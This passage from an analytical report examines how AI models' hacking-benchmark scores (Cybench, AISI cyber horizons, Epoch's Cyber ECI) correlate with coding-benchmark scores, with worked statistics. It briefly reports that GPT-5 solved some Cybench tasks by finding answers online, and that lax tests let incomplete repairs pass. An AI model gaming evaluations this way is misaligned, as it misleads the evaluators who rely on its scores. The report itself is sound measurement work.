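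OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, while software engineers flagged 249. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

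A score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro means the best model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of broken ones, and 482 by the higher. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the engineers' count is right, the remaining passes on broken tasks came from tasks with other faults, where the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. High scores on SWE-bench Pro are hard to interpret because its tests can fail correct work as well as pass incorrect work.

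### Credit for part of a task

Cybench has a subtask score that can reduce its floor effect. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into smaller questions and, in a separate run, asked the model each one in order. For the website task, the first question is which file contains the account credentials, and the last is what the flag is. The subtask score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

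| Model | Tasks solved without guidance (%) | Subtask score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 36.8 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0 | 8.2 |

Subtask scores separate all the tied models and widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 12.5 points to 38.6. They also move o1-preview from a tie for third place to first and put Claude 3 Opus ahead of GPT-4o. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.83, although both come from the same models and the same 40 tasks.

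Part of the disagreement is noise, and part arises because the questions give hints. Asking a model to name the file with the login weakness tells it that there is one, which is much of what an attacker would have to discover. In the run that Zhang and colleagues show, GPT-4o named the wrong file and still retrieved the flag, so it got four-fifths of the credit for a task it had completed. Subtask scores help separate models at the floor, but they make the hacking test more like answering questions about code. This could raise its correlation with a coding benchmark for a reason that has little to do with hacking.

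### More attempts

Testers can also give a model several attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k. With ten attempts, a 5% chance becomes 40%, and a 50% chance becomes 99.9%.

Allowing more attempts per task makes a test easier, which strengthens its correlation with coding when scores are near the floor and weakens it when they are near the ceiling. In the six-model example, allowing ten attempts per task raises the hard CTF test's correlation with coding from 0.78 to 0.96. It lowers the easy CTF test's correlation from 0.78 to 0.57, because every model except the weakest then scores almost 100%. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on Cybench with 30 attempts per task. When the best models are already near the top of a benchmark, scoring them this way removes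 the remaining differences between them.

Attempts are not independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake in interpreting a task. The gain at the floor is therefore usually smaller than the formula predicts. Averaging the attempts instead of counting the best one reduces noise without making the test easier, but it doesn't raise any model's score off the floor.

### Larger token budgets

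A model can fail a hacking task because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

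The harness causes some floors, for example by limiting tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that AISI allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks.

AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did, which widens the gap between generations. The Decoder describes a later AISI analysis in which the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A larger budget therefore removes part of the floor, but it also strengthens the time trend, which raises the raw correlation.

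Coding scores may not respond to larger budgets the way cyber scores do. AISI cites METR results suggesting that gains at high budgets may not continue for all software tasks. If larger budgets raise only the cyber scores, the choice of budget changes only one of the two sets of scores being correlated.

Models given the same limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), where agents find and patch security bugs, the first-placed model scored 80.4% and used 12.5 million tokens per test, while the second scored 78.0% and used 3.5 million. The 2.4-point gap is hard to attribute to skill when the first model used more than three times as many tokens.

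### Splitting the tasks by difficulty

Separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, like Irregular's, show which tasks still separate the models. An average over all three tiers would have obscured the sudden rise in the hard tier. The most useful tier for a correlation is the one where the models' scores are spread around the middle. Under the formula for statistical information in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, a task that a model solves half the time provides about 13 times as much information about the model's ability as one it solves 98% of the time.

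Splitting a test by difficulty can lower the correlation. In the six-model example, a single CTF test made of equal parts easy and hard tasks correlates with coding at 0.92, compared with 0.78 for each part alone, because the easy tasks separate the weak models and the hard tasks separate the strong ones. Splitting helps only if the difficulty of one tier matches the models well, and that tier may be small. A middle tier of Cybench's 40 tasks might contain just 13, so each task would change a model's score by almost 8 percentage points. Splitting also means the analyst could pick the tier with the highest correlation.

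Sometimes no tier fits, because the benchmark has no tasks of the right difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated task difficulties for 25 benchmarks. In eight of them, a gap with no tasks covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range. In HumanEval, the gap covered 16.5%, even with 164 problems. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark score may not reflect any of the improvement, however often the tester repeats the runs. They also used a language model to rewrite existing tasks to the missing difficulties. Three new tasks per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The method does not raise the ceiling, because the target difficulties lie inside the benchmark's existing range.

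An analyst who has only the published scores can try to correct the distortion by transforming them. On a logistic curve, ln[P/(1 − P)] equals a(θ − b), so the transformed scores are a linear function of ability, and every correlation in the six-model table becomes 1. The transformation fails for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, where the logarithm is infinite, and near those values a single task changes the result a great deal. Indices that combine many benchmarks of different difficulty, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, are less affected by floors and ceilings because a model at the floor or ceiling of one test can still score in the middle of another.

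## Scales built to outlast a saturated benchmark

A single benchmark rarely separates models for long. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, and Axios quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as saying that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. To compare models over a longer period, an analyst can use a capability index, which combines many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which expresses ability as a task length. Both cover a wider range of ability than a single benchmark, but their assumptions affect any correlation computed from them.

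### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates each model's capability with a single number, which Epoch AI compares to a chess player's rating. Each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale and a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic curve from the previous section gives a model's predicted score on a benchmark from these three numbers, with the model's capability (C) in place of ability and the benchmark's difficulty (D) in place of the task's. Epoch chooses the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones.

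Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the two difficulties are 4 units apart. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the test's difficulty, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

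Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model gets a value only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Since September 2024, the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year.

### How Epoch fits the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for single subjects. Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one subject. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at mathematics as Epoch would expect a model with a general ECI of 160 to be.

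The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so to build the Cyber ECI, Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks and refits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the cyber benchmarks alone.

In its June 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI counts about fifteen cyber benchmarks instead of 34, but both figures probably describe the same collection. The appendix has 15 entries, which come to exactly 34 if these are counted separately: the AI Security Institute's four difficulty tiers and two simulated networks, two versions of an OpenAI CTF test, and OpenAI's 15 simulated networks. On that count, half of the benchmarks come from OpenAI's testing.

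Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests defence instead, and NL2Bash tests how well models turn plain English into shell commands, which is closer to programming than to hacking. Some scores are averages over single attempts, while others count a task as solved if any of up to 16 attempts succeeds. The fitted difficulties can account for such differences between tests, but not for differences in how testers ran the same test on different models.

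Epoch also had to assume a maximum score for two benchmarks. It found that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities lack a specific enough description, so it sets the maximum at 95%. It sets ExploitGym's maximum at 65%, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the 898 vulnerabilities allow the required attack. Epoch reports that its results don't depend on the ExploitGym maximum as long as it is at least 50%.

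The CyberGym figure could matter more. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change a Pearson correlation, but it does change distances on a logistic curve, especially near the top. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, and Epoch uses 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is more recent than the 67% mentioned above. With a slope of 1, those scores are 0.54 units apart if the maximum is 100%, 0.67 if it is 95% and 0.94 if it is 90%. Epoch suspects that 95% is still too high and that CyberGym is essentially saturated.

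### How far Mythos Preview was ahead

Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the Cyber ECI trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The overlap between these intervals doesn't rule out a real difference between the models, because both estimates rely on the same trend line, and an error in it would move both in the same direction. Much of the jump came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, a set of smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited.

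These figures are for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some testers had used an earlier version, which Epoch places very close to GPT-5.5. This may be why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly tied on AISI's hardest isolated tasks. It also weakens the argument that a second developer had quickly reached the same level.

The finding covers only part of hacking. Epoch knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at public records. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and Epoch can't tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. A correlation between the Cyber ECI and coding ability would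 mainly be about exploiting vulnerabilities that someone has already found.

### Why correlating the two indices is partly circular

The correlation between the Cyber ECI and the general ECI would almost certainly be high, but partly because of the method. Epoch warns that its subject indices all rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether one subject has progressed faster than another in the long run.

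The logistic curve shows why. Suppose that hacking skill, H, rises twice as fast as general capability, C, so that H = 2C, and that a hacking test has a difficulty of 6 and a slope of 1 on the hacking scale. The expected score then depends on H − 6 = 2C − 6 = 2(C − 3). The joint fit allows each model only one capability, so it gives the test a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3. When Epoch estimates capability from this test, it gets C for every model. It would also get C if hacking skill had risen half as fast as general capability, because the fitted slope would then be 0.5.

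In this example the two skills really are linked, and only the difference in pace disappears. A more serious problem arises when old and new models took different hacking tests. Suppose the 2024 models took only an older test and the 2026 models took only a newer one. The hacking scores alone can't show how much harder the newer test is. The joint fit has to estimate this from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the gap in Cyber ECI between the two generations would come from their difference in general ability. The indices would then correlate across generations even if nobody had measured any progress in hacking.

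Real models overlap more than that, since several have scores on both Cybench and newer tests. The published general ECI also comes from a separate fit that includes almost no hacking scores. The circularity is therefore partial, but a correlation coefficient doesn't show how much there is.

The joint fit also assumes that one number can describe a model. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows how this can fail by comparing models with human test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can produce both orderings, so the post estimates four separate abilities. The correlation between coding and hacking scores is partly meant to test whether one number is enough for those two skills.

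The Cyber ECI can still show one-off jumps. A benchmark's difficulty and slope are the same for every model, so the common pace can't put a single model ahead of the rest. Epoch says that the subject indices can also show a family of models going from underperforming to overperforming in a subject. If one developer's models repeatedly had a higher Cyber ECI than general ECI, while a rival's models of the same age did not, that would be evidence of specialisation. This comparison isn't possible for models that lack either score, such as the early version of Mythos Preview, which has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

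### Time horizons

A time horizon uses human working time as the measure of difficulty. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run a model on all the tasks, and fit a curve for its chance of success:

P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and *h* is 60 minutes, the model solves half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

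METR, which introduced the method, has applied it to 228 software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the method uses the same statistical theory as the ECI, with the logarithm of the time humans take as a guide to difficulty. Its reanalysis found that human time predicts difficulty for AI models well overall, but that the relation has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes.

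*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's time-horizon method to mathematical programming puzzles. The paper calls the method a robust way to describe results, but notes that a model's horizon depends on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts for that model.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that release date explains 98% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time. If date explained as much of the variance in cyber horizons for the same models, the earlier formula would give a raw correlation of 0.98 + 0.02 × the date-adjusted correlation. The raw correlation would then be at least 0.96, even if the models that were ahead of the trend in software were all behind it in hacking.

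METR's task set includes cybersecurity tasks alongside software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, so some of the correlation between METR's horizons and a set of hacking horizons would come from this overlap in subject matter.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber horizons

In its May 2026 analysis of hacking horizons, the AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Just over a third of the task durations come from timing experts, and the rest are expert guesses.

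AISI checked its 4.7-month doubling time by leaving out each model in turn, which gave values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizon would grow about 7.6-fold a year with a 4.1-month doubling time and 5.3-fold with a 5.0-month one. The estimate is fairly stable for so few models, but the check covers only the trend before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that depart from it most.

Those two models are also the hardest to measure. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and all six once AISI removed the token limit. To locate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI had almost none.

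Six tasks are also too few to show what a model can do with eight-hour tasks in general. If 20% of such tasks were impossible for a model, a random sample of six would still have a 26% chance of including none of them.

AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate horizons. The limit also keeps models comparable over time, although the published horizons understate what newer models can do.

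### Other estimates, and what equal doubling times show

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate using 291 hacking tasks and the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

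| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 |
| METR's data, as AISI reads them | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 |

The 4.2-month doubling time for software falls within AISI's leave-one-out range for hacking, so these figures give no good reason to think the two horizons grew at different rates. AISI's reading of METR's data leaves out Mythos Preview, and including it shortens the software doubling time to 4 months.

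Horizons are much harder to compare across studies than doubling times are. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from two million to ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that rise equals about ten months of progress.

Horizon estimates also depend on the tasks and the human time estimates. An earlier study by Peters, from June 2025, found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models. At that rate, horizons would have tripled in the eight months before Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out, but the Lyptus figure is about 30 times Peters's. Most of the difference probably comes from the method. Peters gave models one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and took all of his longer tasks from CTF competitions.

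Similar doubling times for coding and hacking are compatible with almost any correlation between models. Here are four invented models, released four months apart:

| Model | Coding horizon (minutes) | Hacking horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 80 |
| D | 160 | 40 |

Fitting an exponential curve to either column gives a doubling time of exactly four months. Yet the raw correlation between the logarithms of the horizons is only 0.11, and the date-adjusted correlation is −1. Models A and D are above the trend in coding and below it in hacking, and the reverse is true of B and C.

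Hacking and coding horizons can also double at different rates and still be perfectly correlated. If every model's hacking horizon were proportional to the square root of its coding horizon, hacking horizons would take twice as long to double, but the logarithms of the two horizons would correlate at 1. AISI's comparison with METR therefore supports the claim that both abilities have advanced quickly, but it provides little evidence that one produces the other.

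### The dispute over units

AI progress looks steady on the ECI, where it follows a straight line, but seems to accelerate rapidly when measured by a time horizon that doubles every few months. Critics of these scales argue that the data can't show which description is right, because ability has no natural unit.

Let c = e^C and d = e^D. With a slope of 1, the ECI's formula, 1/[1 + e^(−(C − D))], becomes c/(c + d), which predicts exactly the same scores. If C rises by equal steps, c grows exponentially, so the same progress looks like a straight line when plotted as C and an exponential curve when plotted as c. Benchmark scores can't be used to rule out either scale, because both predict the same scores.

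The time-horizon formula has the same form, with *h* in place of c and *t* in place of d. The two kinds of scale also roughly agree. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months in METR's data.

The choice of scale affects how large a recent advance appears. When a horizon doubles in a few months, it gains as many minutes as in all the time before. If minutes measured ability directly, those months would bring as much progress as everything earlier, but on the ECI they add about 5 points. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that combined indices may be an attempt to extract more information from benchmarks than they contain. It recommends tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs side by side, and looking at how people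 use AI and what they will pay for it.

Epoch AI accepts that an ECI value means nothing by itself and that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. It defends the scale as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. That is hard to test, because the equal spacing comes from the logistic curve that Epoch chose. The practical case for such scales is more persuasive. An index lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. A time horizon, as Peters argues, is easy to explain to a policymaker, who will understand what it means for a model to complete a six-minute hacking task half the time.

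The dispute matters less for correlations than for claims about acceleration. Changing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so a rank correlation stays the same, but a Pearson correlation does change. If six models have horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes, the Pearson correlation between the horizons and their logarithms is 0.91, even though both represent the same measurements. An analyst should therefore choose the scale in advance or report the result on both.

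Measuring the gap between models by release date avoids much of the problem. In a later comparison on 70 of its hacking tasks, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest models released four months before it. The comparison needs no unit of ability because it matches one model's results with those of others. Epoch's estimate of 7 months for Mythos Preview is less certain. The model scored above every earlier one, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing as a straight line on the ECI's scale.

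### Measuring models by how they solve easy tasks

All these scales still need some tasks that models fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, proposes a way to compare models on tasks they all solve. Two models with the same perfect score may have reached the answers differently, and their transcripts record those differences.

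The researchers simulated saturation with existing models and benchmarks. For each half-year, they took the three best models from the previous half-year and set aside every task that all three had solved. A language model then compared a newer model's successful transcripts on those easy tasks with transcripts from seven or eight older models of known ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how the newer model would do on the harder tasks.

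Across 16 newer models and four subjects, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method reduced the error from 2.14 to 0.14 in coding and from 1.39 to 0.26 in cybersecurity, where the tasks came from the CTF benchmarks Cybench and InterCode.

However, the baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and newer models are usually better. Predicting ability from release dates would have been a tougher comparison, but the main results don't include one. Part of the method's advantage may come from detecting that a transcript belongs to a newer kind of model.

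It also failed when a new kind of model appeared. For five of the first reasoning models, released in early 2025, the predictions for mathematics were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a mean squared error of 6.20. The same check wasn't possible for coding or hacking because too few earlier models had been tested on those benchmarks.

The leading closed models pose another difficulty because their developers usually hide the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the error in cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75. The method beat the baseline on six closed models with hidden reasoning, but the researchers tested those models only on coding.

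If the method proves reliable, it could supply cyber scores for models that now tie at the top of Cybench. Using it for both cyber and coding scores would require care. If the same language model judged both sets of transcripts and was biased towards a particular style of working, it would raise or lower a model's two scores together and so increase the correlation between them.

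## A worked analysis of published cyber and coding scores

The easiest way to pair the scores, taking each model's Cybench score from one leaderboard and its SWE-bench Verified score from another, mixes harnesses. TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense*, which copies Cybench's official leaderboard, gives OpenAI's o1-preview 10%. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, which runs the Cybench tasks in its own harness, gives it 20%. For SWE-bench Verified, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists GPT-5 at 74.9%, the figure OpenAI reported, while a US government tester measured 63.0%.

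### Seven models from one tester

That tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, gives both scores for seven models, all released in 2025. No tester appears to have published both scores for six or more models spread over 2024, 2025 and 2026, so a comparison over the full period has to combine scores from different testers.

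In the table, "day" counts from the release of DeepSeek R1, and the residuals are the differences from a straight-line trend fitted to these seven models.

| Model | Released (2025) | Day | Coding score (%) | Cyber score (%) | Coding residual | Cyber residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January | 0 | 25.4 | 16.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 122 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
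| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May | 128 | 44.6 | 35.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| gpt-oss | 5 August | 197 | 42.6 | 49.5 | −11.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 199 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 9.3 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August | 213 | 54.8 | 40.0 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 290 | 56.2 | 40.0 | −6.1 | −16.0 |

A score of 46.9% can't come from a single attempt at each of 40 tasks, so CAISI must have averaged several attempts. That average is still a single-attempt success rate.

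**Pearson correlation.** The mean coding score is 50.5 and the mean cyber score is 43.2. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 1,067.5, and the squared deviations add up to 1,196.9 for coding and 1,753.5 for cyber. The correlation is therefore 1,067.5/√(1,196.9 × 1,753.5), or 0.74. Fisher's *z* is 0.94 with a standard error of 1/√4, which gives a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.96 for the correlation.

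The **rank correlation** is lower, at 0.56, with an approximate interval of −0.34 to 0.92. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 24.5, and 16 of that comes from gpt-oss, which is second from last at coding but second from top at hacking.

Release date correlates with coding scores at 0.61 and with hacking scores at 0.55. When each score is regressed on release date, the products of the residuals add up to 580.6, and the squared residuals to 749.8 and 1,223.4. The date-adjusted correlation between coding and hacking is therefore 0.61, with an interval of −0.40 to 0.95.

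From each model to the next, in order of release, coding scores change by +41.3, −22.1, −2.0, +20.4, −8.2 and +1.4, and cyber scores by +30.2, −11.4, +14.0, +24.0, −33.5 and 0. The correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.79. Five of the six changes are from one developer's model to another's, so they reflect differences between companies more than progress over time.

When each model is dropped in turn, the Pearson correlation ranges from 0.45 without R1 to 0.81 without gpt-oss. The date-adjusted correlation ranges from 0.45 to 0.72, with the same two models at the extremes. The time trend depends entirely on R1, since without it release date explains less than 0.1% of the variance in either score. Dropping GPT-5 changes little, which is reassuring because CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online.

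Replacing each score P with its log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], raises the Pearson correlation to 0.77 and the date-adjusted correlation to 0.64. None of the seven models scored 0% or 100%, so the log-odds can be calculated for every score without adjustment. The interval for the Pearson correlation becomes 0.04 to 0.96, which excludes zero, whereas the interval for the untransformed scores just includes it.

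Using the developers' own coding scores for Opus 4 and GPT-5 has a larger effect. Kaliaperumal lists these as 72.5% for Opus 4 and 74.9% for GPT-5. But CAISI found Opus 4 ahead, as did the benchmark's own team when it ran both models in the same harness (SWE-bench, 2025). Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since Epoch AI notes on its SWE-bench page that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. With the developers' scores for these two models and CAISI's for the rest, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.74 to 0.81, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.97. The date-adjusted correlation rises to 0.74.

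### Open and closed models

The date-adjusted correlation of 0.61 comes mostly from GPT-5 and Opus 4. These two models are above the trend on both tests, and together they account for about 410 of the 580.6 points in the sum of products. They are also the only closed models in the table. The other five have open weights, which anyone can download.

The average release dates of the closed and open models are only five days apart, but the closed models score on average 20 points higher in coding and 24 points higher in hacking. Adjusting for date doesn't remove these gaps, so the date-adjusted correlation largely reflects the difference between closed and open models.

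An analyst can control for whether a model is open by adding a column to both regressions, with 1 for open models and 0 for closed ones. The correlation between the residuals is then −0.60. It is negative partly because Opus 4 is better than GPT-5 at coding but worse at hacking, and because gpt-oss, compared with the other open models, is weak at coding for its date but strong at hacking. The interval runs from −0.97 to 0.60, which includes zero, so this is not evidence that the two skills conflict.

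The correlation of −0.60 is not a better answer than 0.61, because this adjustment, like an adjustment for date, may remove the effect we are trying to measure. We can't tell from the table whether the closed models are better at hacking because they are better at coding or only because their developers had more money and staff.

### Adding models from 2024 and 2026

Covering a longer period requires scores from testers other than CAISI. The table below adds five models, each with cyber and coding scores from the same source. These models are only a selection, and the test conditions differ from CAISI's in every row.

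| Model | Released | Coding score (%) | Cyber score (%) | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 27.2 | 12.5 | HAL, one run of each test |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 22 October 2024 | 38.0 | 20.0 | HAL, one run of each test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 80.9 | 89 | Anthropic, 35 Cybench tasks, 30 attempts averaged |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 79.6 | 96 | Anthropic, 35 Cybench tasks, 30 attempts averaged |
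| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 93.9 | 100 | Anthropic, 35 Cybench tasks, 10 attempts averaged |

The coding scores for the first two come from HAL's SWE-bench leaderboard. Those for the Anthropic models come from ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* and the SWE-bench leaderboards kept by Steel and LLM Stats. The Anthropic models' cyber scores come from *Section 3* of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, which adds that Anthropic ran these tests with extended thinking turned off. Even the coding scores vary by source, as Kaliaperumal lists Opus 4.5 at 76.8% instead of 80.9%.

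With all twelve models, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.74 to 0.94 and the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.90, as expected over a longer period. Date now explains 77% of the variance in coding scores and 78% in cyber scores, and this shared time trend alone would give a raw correlation of 0.77. Kaliaperumal found a similar figure for coding, with date explaining 78% of the variance in a straight-line fit to the log-odds of 14 SWE-bench Verified scores.

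The date-adjusted correlation is 0.72, and its interval, 0.21 to 0.92, now excludes zero. Dropping any one model leaves the correlation between 0.68 and 0.79. This looks like good evidence that models that are better at coding than expected for their date are also better than expected at hacking.

But all seven closed models are above the trend on both tests, and all five open models are below it on both. Adjusting for whether a model is open, as well as for date, lowers the correlation from 0.72 to −0.26. Dropping one model at a time could not reveal this, because it leaves at least four models in each group. CAISI tested all the open models, while five of the seven closed ones have scores from HAL or Anthropic. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', so some of the gap between the groups may come from the harness.

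Mythos Preview's 100% on Cybench has infinite log-odds, so the calculation uses a slightly lower score. Counting the result as half a task short of full marks, or 34.5 out of 35, gives a date-adjusted correlation of 0.80. Counting it as half an attempt short, or 349.5 out of 350, gives 0.83. The Pearson correlation is 0.95 either way.

Even a near-perfect correlation reveals little about training, as three other Anthropic models show. On HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of the coding test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54% at its high reasoning setting, Opus 4.1 scored 61% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 68%. Their scores on the official Cybench leaderboard are 20%, 38% and 55%. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.9999.

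According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude's earlier success at CTFs was a byproduct of general improvement, but for Sonnet 4.5, the last model in that series, a small team worked on improving its ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. The Cybench score still rose by 17 points in under two months. The coefficient can't show how much of that rise came from the team's work.

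### All the results together

Brackets give 95% intervals. There are none for the changes, because neighbouring changes share a model and Fisher's formula does not apply.

| Statistic | Seven models, one tester | Twelve models, three testers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.74 (−0.04 to 0.96) | 0.94 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Rank correlation | 0.56 (−0.34 to 0.92) | 0.90 (0.68 to 0.97) |
| Date-adjusted correlation | 0.61 (−0.40 to 0.95) | 0.72 (0.21 to 0.92) |
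| Correlation of successive changes | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pearson, dropping each model in turn | 0.45 to 0.81 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Date-adjusted, dropping each model in turn | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.79 |
| Pearson on log-odds | 0.77 (0.04 to 0.96) | 0.95 (0.83 to 0.99) |
| Date-adjusted on log-odds | 0.64 (−0.36 to 0.95) | 0.80 (0.38 to 0.95) |
| Adjusted for date and open weights | −0.60 (−0.97 to 0.60) | −0.26 (−0.77 to 0.44) |

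The raw correlation is positive under every choice of models, coefficient and scale. With CAISI's seven models, the interval for the date-adjusted correlation includes zero on both scales. Using the developers' coding scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4 doesn't change this.

Other conclusions depend on a single choice. Changing the scale, or the source of the coding scores for two models, changes whether the seven-model Pearson correlation is statistically significant. Combining scores from different testers changes whether the date-adjusted correlation is significant. Adjusting for open weights changes the sign of the date-adjusted correlation, and the analyst can't tell from the scores whether that adjustment is right.

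### Four models from spring 2026

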